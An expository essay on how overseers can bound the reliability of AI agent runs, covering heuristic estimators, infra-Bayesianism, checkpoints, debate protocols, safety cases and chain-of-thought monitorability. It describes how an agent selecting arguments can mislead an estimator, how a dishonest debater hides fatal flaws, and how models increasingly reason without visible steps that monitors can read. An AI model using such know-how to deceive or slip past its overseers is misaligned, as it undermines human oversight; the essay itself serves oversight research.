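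"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" lists six properties that a good estimator should have, including that it respects proofs and ignores irrelevant arguments, and reports that no known estimator has all six. The paper's best attempt tracks selected correlations but often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1. The paper doesn't require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because that is impossible. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each either 1 or −1, and the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that $A=1$ raises the estimate to 1, but if $B$ and $C$ are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the error grows from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which valid arguments to present can usually mislead the estimator on purpose. An overseer should therefore be wary of estimates based only on the arguments an agent offers for its own work.

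Christiano and colleagues point out that a logical inductor wouldn't change a price just because it was given a good heuristic argument, though it would learn to rely on arguments of that kind if they kept predicting well.

### Estimates that compete with sampling

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has continued the work. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it has been given imply that its estimate is 0.05 too high on average, it should have lowered the estimate by 0.05. The paper also states a *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that adequately explains it. If the principle is false, some estimates may stay wrong no matter what arguments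 people find.

ARC now has a more concrete target, which Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes as predicting properties of a neural network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling would, with a certificate. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents the conjecture behind this target. The conjecture, called the *matching sampling principle*, is that anything random sampling can estimate can be estimated at least as well by an algorithm that works from the structure of the system.

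Estimating failure rates from structure would help an overseer most when failures are rare. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, whereas an estimate from structure might not require observing any failures. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate a model's probability of catastrophic failure this way and then train the model to lower it. Several parts of the plan are still missing, including estimators that work widely enough.

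The Alignment Research Center reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling for estimating the expected value of a random product. A run's reliability is such an expected value if each step counts as 1 when right and 0 when wrong. But computing it requires a known distribution over the steps, which an overseer with only a credal set lacks.

In 2025 David Matolcsi argued in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that explaining a model within a limited compute budget requires deciding which parts of its behaviour are worth explaining, and that nobody knows how to decide this. ARC later replied that the problem seems to disappear if one replaces the single estimator with a family of estimators, one for each compute budget. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet". This seems fair, since the agenda's main principle is still a conjecture.

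### Planning against the worst distribution

Logical inductors and heuristic estimators both output single numbers, whereas Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of *infra-Bayesianism* works with sets of distributions. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes the theory's basic objects as a generalisation of credal sets. The theory starts from a different limitation, which is that the world is more complex than the agent, so none of the agent's hypotheses can describe it completely. Each hypothesis specifies only some regularities, such as "every other bit is 0", and leaves everything else open. The agent chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward, as if an opponent, whom Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, picked the worst distribution that the hypothesis allows.

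Updating on evidence is the delicate part. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel, writing as Diffractor) gives an example with two possible environments. In both, the agent watches a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, it scores 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it scores 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it scores 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent should clearly say "tails" after tails, so the remaining choice is what to say after heads.

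| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "tails" after heads | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Say "heads" after heads | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent plans to say "tails". The coin then lands heads. If the agent updates each environment separately, "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. The infra-Bayesian update also stores the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts restores the comparison in the table, so the agent says "tails".

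An agent that updates this way always carries out the plan it would have chosen in advance. Free evidence therefore can't lower its guaranteed reward, so dilation doesn't harm its decisions, though its probability ranges may still widen.

### What learning costs

An agent rarely knows in advance which hypothesis is true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, measure how much it loses by having to learn. Let $V$ be the best worst-case reward per round for an agent that knows the true hypothesis, and $r_t$ the reward in round $t$. After $T$ rounds, the *regret* is

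$$T\,V-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

For the stuck agent that could retry or ask a person, $V$ is 0.7, the lowest success probability in the range for asking. If the agent has to discover the range for each option and succeeds 650 times in 1,000 rounds, its regret is 700 − 650 = 50. The success probability may change within the range every round and may depend on the agent's earlier actions.

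Appel and Kosoy prove bounds that grow roughly as $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per round shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. For robust Markov decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, regret over $T$ episodes is at most about

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The previous bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. Even so, the new bound is large for modest problems. With 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps, it falls below 1 per episode only after about 2 million episodes, and in their setting the guaranteed reward for a whole episode is never more than 1. A language-model agent whose state is its whole history has vastly more than 10 states.

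Part of their method resembles logical induction. An internal prediction market estimates what will happen, and each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's estimates contradict it. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates what an action earns. This bettor is necessary because a hypothesis may set only a lower bound on those earnings. If the bound is 0.7 and the action earns 0.8, repeated estimates of 0.9 are consistent with the hypothesis but too high. The market's odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so none of them can profit forever.

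Unlike the logical induction criterion, this gives a bound for any fixed number of rounds. With 1,000 hypotheses and 95% confidence, the market's total error against any true hypothesis is at most $\ln 40{,}000$, about 10.6, however many rounds there are. (The error is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that never exceeds 1 in a single round.)

The bounds limit how much experience the agent needs, but not how much computation. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve $\sqrt T$ regret for robust Markov decision processes. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives one for a simpler problem without states, in which unknown linear equations link each action to its average outcome.

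A basic version of their learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of action and average outcome that it considers possible. The ellipsoid starts small, so the learner's estimates are optimistic. The learner picks the action with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid, repeats it for a block of rounds, and enlarges the ellipsoid if the average outcome falls outside. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so few are necessary. This version's regret over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{2/3}$. A refined version achieves $\sqrt T$ in polynomial time, and no learner can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

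Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard. As with credal networks, the fast methods depend on a special structure and don't extend far beyond it.

### Caution over long runs

Planning for the worst can look far too cautious when a run is long. Suppose each of 100 steps succeeds with probability between 0.95 and 0.99, and the run needs all of them. The run then succeeds with probability between 0.006 and 0.366. A worst-case planner would give up the task for any alternative with a guaranteed 1% chance of success, even if the true rate per step is 0.99 and the run would succeed more than a third of the time. As runs get longer, the lower bounds of very different plans all approach zero, and a planner can no longer use the worst case to distinguish between them.

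Appel and Kosoy reply that low regret prevents such excessive caution when the environment isn't hostile. An agent can have many hypotheses, and several can be true at once. For example, one hypothesis might be that each step succeeds with probability at least 0.95, and another that the probability is at least 0.98. If both are true, an agent with low regret against both must eventually succeed in at least $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, of its runs on average, because the more favourable hypothesis guarantees that rate, so it can't keep choosing the alternative with a 1% chance of success.

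This answers the objection for an agent that performs many similar tasks and starts each one afresh. It is a weak answer for a single run, because the guarantee concerns averages over many rounds and an agent that deletes a database may not get another round. The guarantee also requires a favourable hypothesis that is true. If every true hypothesis allows complete failure, $V$ is 0 and an agent that achieves nothing has no regret.

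### The same hard problem under each theory

| Theory | Soundness | Tightness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Only in the limit | Prices become exact for provable and refutable statements, at no known date | Computable, but impractical |
| Heuristic estimators | None, the error can go either way | Often close, sometimes completely wrong | Low for simple versions |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Sound if a hypothesis is true | As tight as the hypothesis, possibly vacuous | Polynomial in a special linear case, NP-hard for some small generalisations |

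In the example of the web service with 200 changes, the upper probability that the service is down is exactly 2/3 if a list of 200 60-digit numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and less than 2/3 otherwise. A logical inductor would eventually assign the correct probability to the statement "this list splits evenly", but perhaps only after an exhaustive search had settled whether it was true.

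A heuristic estimator can answer at once. There are about $8\times10^{59}$ ways to split the list. If the numbers look random and have an even total, the difference between the two sums behaves like a normal variable with a standard deviation of about $9\times10^{60}$, so each split balances with probability around $9\times10^{-62}$. The expected number of balanced splits is about 0.07, which gives roughly a 7% chance that one exists. By the same reasoning, the best split should come so close to balancing that the upper probability is 2/3 for practical purposes. This is much tighter than the outer bound of 5/6 from treating the states separately. But the 7% may be badly wrong. No balanced split exists if all the numbers except one are multiples of 3, and one certainly exists if the list consists of 100 pairs of equal numbers, but an estimator that lacks the relevant argument will give 7%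 in both cases.

In infra-Bayesianism, an agent plans against the worst split, but finding that split is the NP-hard problem the overseer started with. An agent that can't solve it could plan with the outer bound of 5/6 instead. This keeps the guarantee but makes the agent more cautious than the theory requires.

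## Which approximations an overseer could accept

An overseer has to accept or reject a run even when nobody can compute its exact interval. They then rely on what others can prove, and proving that a run could fail often is much easier than proving that it can't.

### Proving danger and proving safety

Suppose a credal network of small treewidth describes the run under strong independence, and the overseer wants the worst-case failure probability to stay below some limit $r$. If the worst case reaches $r$, a critic can prove it briefly by naming one extreme distribution from each local credal set. These distributions form an ordinary Bayesian network, and the overseer can compute its failure probability quickly because the treewidth is small. Such a proof always exists because the failure probability is linear in each local distribution when the rest of the network is fixed, so some combination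 of extreme distributions attains the maximum.

A developer who thinks the worst case stays below $r$ has no comparable proof to offer in general. Mauá and colleagues proved that deciding whether the worst case reaches $r$ is NP-hard. If every safe run had a short proof of its safety, then NP would equal coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "no" answer has a short proof. Nobody has ruled out that the two classes are equal, but most complexity theorists expect them to differ.

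In the example of the web service with 200 changes, a critic who claims that the service can be down with probability 2/3 can list the changes that threaten database A, and the overseer can check the claim by adding up two columns of numbers. A developer who claims that it can't has to rule out about $8\times10^{59}$ ways to split the list. A short proof sometimes exists, for instance when all the numbers but one are multiples of 3, but unless NP equals coNP, no type of short proof covers every list that can't be split into two equal sums.

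A safety margin often removes the difficulty. For the web service, the approximation scheme gets within 0.004 of the true worst case, which is enough to prove that the worst case is below 0.68. Margins stop helping when the state must store a lot of information, as in the chain that serves 20 customers. If success and failure are swapped in that chain, the worst-case failure probability is either 1 or about 0.07. Short proofs for all the cases at 0.07 would again imply that NP equals coNP.

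Whoever wants the run accepted should therefore bear the burden of proof. If the critic bore it, a run could pass just because the worst case was hard to find. The developer, unlike the critic, can also redesign the run until it has a short proof, for example by adding checks or removing an unknown that many steps share. The critic is still useful, because finding one bad combination is enough to show that the run fails for the given credal sets. The developer can then reply only by showing that the sets were too wide, which takes new evidence about the agent.

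This rule rejects some safe runs because nobody can prove they are safe. That is acceptable if a failure would delete a customer's database, but not if it would waste ten minutes. When failures do little harm, an overseer can rely on the agent's record instead of proofs.

### Four conditions

An overseer can reasonably accept an estimate of reliability that meets four conditions. The direction of its error is known, and it comes with a measure of how far it is from the exact value. Its assumption about dependence has been stated and tested. Checking the estimate also takes less work than finding it.

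An estimate that is right on average can still mislead if the direction of its error is unknown, because people and agents use estimates to choose between plans, and choosing favours errors on the high side. Suppose ten plans all have a true reliability of 0.85, and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.93, so a plan that should fail a threshold of 0.90 will usually pass. A lower bound that is never too high is safe from this problem, and so is an estimate with a known maximum error.

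The gap matters because a sound bound can be useless, and an overseer can't tell why from the bound alone. Say the threshold is 0.80 and an outer bound guarantees only 0.40. If a search for bad cases has found nothing below 0.85, the bound may be loose, and more computation might tighten it enough for the run to be accepted. If the search has found a case at 0.45, no amount of computation will raise the bound to 0.80, and the developer has to improve the agent or learn more about it.

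Declaring the dependence assumption means stating what each step confidence is conditional on. In the running example, the same 20 ranges guaranteed either 0.358 or nothing, depending on what they were conditional on. The test should then measure the quantity the bound depends on. In the batch with one corrupt file, the correlation between any two steps is too weak to notice in 300 runs, but multiplying the step confidences predicts about 108 flawless runs and the log contains none. The overseer can use e-values to keep testing the assumption while the agent is in use. Weaker assumptions are easier to defend but give less precise bounds, and De Bock warns that bounds under epistemic irrelevance may be too conservative to be useful in practice.

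Cheap checking matters because the agent or its developer may have computed the bound, and either could be mistaken or dishonest. Take the agent that keeps trying to log in, where each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.3 and locks the account with probability at most 0.02. Someone claims that the account ends up locked with probability at most 0.0625. To check this, the overseer assumes that the claim holds from the next attempt on and computes the worst case for the current one:

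$$0.02+(1-0.3-0.02)\times0.0625=0.0625.$$

The result doesn't exceed the claimed value, so by induction the claim holds for any number of attempts. In a model with a thousand states, finding the right values may take several rounds of solving linear equations, but checking them takes one pass like this.

The main methods meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Method | Direction of error | Gap | Dependence between steps | Checking | Reasonable use |
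|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of marginals | Too low if no step's success is negatively correlated with earlier success, otherwise unknown | Unknown without a second bound | Testable on labelled runs | One multiplication per step | A floor, after testing |
| Adding failures | Floor never too high | Small when the sum is small | No assumption | One addition per step | A floor for short or very reliable runs |
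| Outer bounds | Floor never too high if the model is right | Known if a search supplies an inner bound | Stated in the model | Often one pass | A floor for runs with loops and branches |
| Propagated scores | Unknown | Unknown | Often hidden in a formula or trained weights | Easy to recompute, which proves little | Choosing which runs to inspect |
| Whole-run estimates | Either way, with a stated chance of error | Confidence interval | No assumption about steps, but runs must be independent and typical | Regrading a sample of runs | Approving a kind of task |

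The product needs no further test of dependence if the ranges apply to survival factors.

### Checkpoints in a long run

Suppose a run has 200 steps, each of which fails with probability 0.01. Adding the failure probabilities gives an upper bound of 2 on the chance that at least one step fails, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. If the steps are independent, the probability that they all succeed is 0.99^200, or about 0.134. An overseer would not accept the run based on either figure.

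Now suppose a checker examines the work after every 20 steps. It misses 5% of bad blocks and never rejects a good one, and the agent redoes every block that the checker rejects. An attempt at a block goes wrong with probability at most $20\times0.01=0.2$. It therefore goes wrong and gets past the checker with probability at most 0.01, and the checker rejects it with probability at most 0.19. Allowing for repeated attempts, the probability that the agent ends up with a bad block is at most

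$$\frac{0.01}{1-0.19}\approx0.0123 .$$

The failure bounds for the ten blocks add up to about 0.123, so the run succeeds with probability at least 0.877. Multiplying the ten survival factors instead would lower the failure bound only to 0.117, so addition loses little precision. In the worst case, the agent needs about 247 steps on average instead of 200.

The guarantee depends on conditional assumptions:

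- Each step of an attempt must fail with probability at most 0.01, given that all the blocks accepted so far are good. This has to hold for repeated attempts too, whatever went wrong in the earlier ones.
- The checker must miss a bad block with probability at most 0.05, given everything that has happened before.
- Rejecting a block must undo its effects. If step 7 sent an email, no later check can take it back.

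The assumption about repeated attempts is the most doubtful, because a rejected block is probably a hard one. Suppose the 20% consists of blocks that the agent can never get right. It will keep trying until a bad version gets past the checker. If hard blocks occur independently, the run then fails with probability $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89. A limit on attempts prevents this. If the agent may try each block only twice and must then hand it to a person, a bad block gets through with probability at most

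$$0.2\times(0.05+0.95\times0.05)=0.0195,$$

however the second attempt turns out. The total is at most 0.195. The price is that the agent may hand over as many as 18% of blocks.

False alarms raise the risk slightly, because they give the agent extra chances to make a mistake that the checker misses. If the checker also rejects 10% of good blocks, the original bound rises from 0.123 to 0.137.

Even with a check after every step, the bound is 0.101, because about 5% of mistakes get through wherever the checkpoints are. Lowering the total to 0.01 with ten checkpoints requires a checker that misses at most 0.4% of bad blocks. Showing this with 95% confidence takes a test on 748 bad blocks without a miss, compared with 59 for a 5% miss rate. The test blocks must also resemble the bad blocks the agent will produce in use, including any that are hard to recognise as bad.

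### Flaws that nobody can locate

Some work has flaws that even a capable checker can't locate. Researchers met this problem while studying *debate*, a proposed form of oversight in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One debater breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to settle. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that in tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and had no solution.

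The standard example is a large number $x$ that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims $x$ is prime. To support this, it splits the range of possible factors into 100 intervals and claims that none contains a factor. A fast test shows that $x$ is not prime, so both debaters know some interval contains a factor. But no known method finds the factors of such a number quickly on ordinary computers, so the honest debater can't tell which interval to dispute.

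A critic may know that a 200-step run contains a mistake, because the final result is wrong, and still be unable to name the faulty step. An overseer who rejects a run only when somebody points to a faulty step will accept such runs. This strengthens the case for putting the burden of proof on whoever wants the run accepted.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the second debater has to do. The *prover*, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims. The *estimator*, Bob, gives a joint probability distribution over which of them are true. Alice then picks one claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. She earns a reward if Bob's next probabilities contradict his previous one in the direction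 she predicted. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the example of the 100 intervals, he can say that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He then assigns each claim a 0.99 probability of being true, and a probability of 0 that all of them are true. Whichever interval Alice picks, he is probably off by only 0.01, so she earns almost nothing.

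But Bob can use the same answer against an honest argument. Suppose all 20 steps of Alice's argument are right. Bob says that exactly one is wrong, as in the batch with one corrupt file, and gives each step a 0.95 probability of being right. He has rejected the whole argument, though his probability for each step is off by only 0.05.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each of these claims has the wrong truth value with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

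$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le\rho\,\varepsilon ,$$

however the errors depend on one another. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do has $\rho=4$, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The telephone survey in Adams and Levine's paper has $\rho=10$, which turns an uncertainty of 0.02 per report into at most 0.2 for the conclusion. An argument that needs all $q$ of its steps has $\rho=q$, which gives the same bound as adding failure probabilities.

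For a debate of $d$ rounds, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every smaller claim correctly, earns at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$ on average. For any prover, there is an estimator with only moderately more computing power that holds the prover's average reward to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta ,$$

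where the estimator can make $\eta$ smaller by using more computation. This limit doesn't depend on stability. If an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it still doesn't reward false ones, so its errors fall on the safe side.

The rewards shrink as $\rho$ grows, so training needs about $\rho^{d}$ debates before it gets a useful signal. Suppose an argument has 256 steps, all of them necessary, and Alice repeatedly splits it in half. Each split has $\rho=2$ and there are eight rounds, so training needs about $2^8=256$ debates, one for every step. Debate then takes as much work as checking each step, and it reduces the work only for arguments with redundancy. If Alice instead splits the argument into $q$ pieces at once, the estimator's computation grows as $2^{3q}$, a factor of about $10^{18}$ for 20 pieces.

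A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, whose original stability condition used conditional probabilities. Beth Barnes had objected, in the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the protocol, that the original condition excluded every argument in which errors can add up, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected condition admits these arguments but has the drawback just described. Barnes also said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from the original post, because it rejects both honest and obfuscated arguments when the aim was to tell them apart. This limitation matters less to an overseer who mainly fears accepting bad runs than to a developer whose good runs depend on long chains.

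Other objections concern the assumptions. Geoffrey Irving agreed in the discussion that the estimator must know what the prover knows, so the guarantee may not hold if a strong model argues against a weak one. He also agreed that human judges with a shared bias could make the result unsafe. The summary bases stable arguments on many independent pieces of evidence and states that somebody must have reason to believe they are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum note, works out what happens if they aren't. If 101 pieces of evidence all rely on the same outdated file, and the file is wrong 5% of the time, the majority is also wrong 5% of the time, although each piece looks normal when a judge checks it alone. If errors have a correlation of even 0.01, averaging any number of pieces reduces the variance no more than averaging 100 independent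 ones.

There is little evidence about how the protocol works in practice. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play both roles on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's calibration didn't improve consistently, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. Guan and Hou attribute these results to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way such models learn, but say the results don't refute the protocol. The experiment used small models and shallow debates and didn't test obfuscation, so it is weak evidence about debate between today's best models.

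Debate could train agents to argue honestly, but even then the theorems would not let an overseer accept a particular run. They concern averages over many questions, and the overseer would need a bound for that run. The proof also shows that a good estimator exists without giving a practical way to construct one.

### Confidence in safety cases

Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries have long argued over whether to quantify the uncertainty in such reasoning. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones, so the reliability of the case depends on the reliability of those claims, much as the reliability of an agent's run depends on that of its steps.

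NASA's critical review *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 proposed methods, according to Rushby (2017). Its abstract reports little evidence that any of them would give practitioners trustworthy results. The methods' proponents usually offered one example with a plausible result instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. Confidence scores for agents can have the same weakness if nobody has compared them with the outcomes of real runs.

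Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby defend a more limited use of numbers. They want sound reasoning to justify a case's main claim, and probability to assess the remaining doubt. A method in this tradition combines the confidence in smaller claims based on what is known about how those claims depend on each other, and uses the Fréchet bounds where nothing is known. Its proponents say it withstands Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

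The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Fréchet bounds make the direction of the error known without any assumption about dependence, which addresses the complaint about bad formulas. They don't address the complaint about inputs, because an expert's 95% confidence in a claim may not match how often such claims are true. The bounds are most useful for showing what a case can't support. For example, if a case depends on 20 claims, each held with 95% confidence, the lower bound on the probability that all of them are true is zero.

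Safety cases for AI have the same structure. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) assumes stable arguments, good human judgement and a debate protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments. It also requires the system to be used where a small error rate can't cause unacceptable outcomes. If a case needs four such claims and each has 95% confidence, the confidence that all four hold is at least 0.80. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach has a harder requirement, a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large language model.

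### Cheaper proofs and fewer visible steps

Machine-checked proofs became much easier to produce in 2026, which affects what an overseer can ask for. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Such proofs fit very well with the condition that checking should take little effort. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that a small, trustworthy program rejects every invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense.

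If an agent proves that its edit to the date parser can never crash, the overseer can remove crashes in that code from the list of possible failures, but the proof covers only the stated property. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's guarantees apply to inputs below 64 MB in a modelled computing environment. They also don't cover whether a program does what its users want. Making proofs easier to write doesn't help when every proof is too long to write down, as may happen for the worst-case failure probability of a credal network.

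Meanwhile, models increasingly solve problems without visible steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on these tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

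The trend will probably continue. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) find in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that better base models reason better without written steps. They also call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, so their finding weakens an argument the company relies on.

Nobody can assign a confidence to a step that leaves no record. If an agent used to reach a diagnosis in ten written steps and now does so in one, the overseer has to measure the reliability of the whole diagnosis from past outcomes. Checks on results, including tests, proofs and checkpoints, still work. But a checker that catches mistakes partly by reading the agent's reasoning may miss more of them with each new model. An overseer who relies on the 5% in the checkpoint example therefore has to measure it again whenever the model changes.
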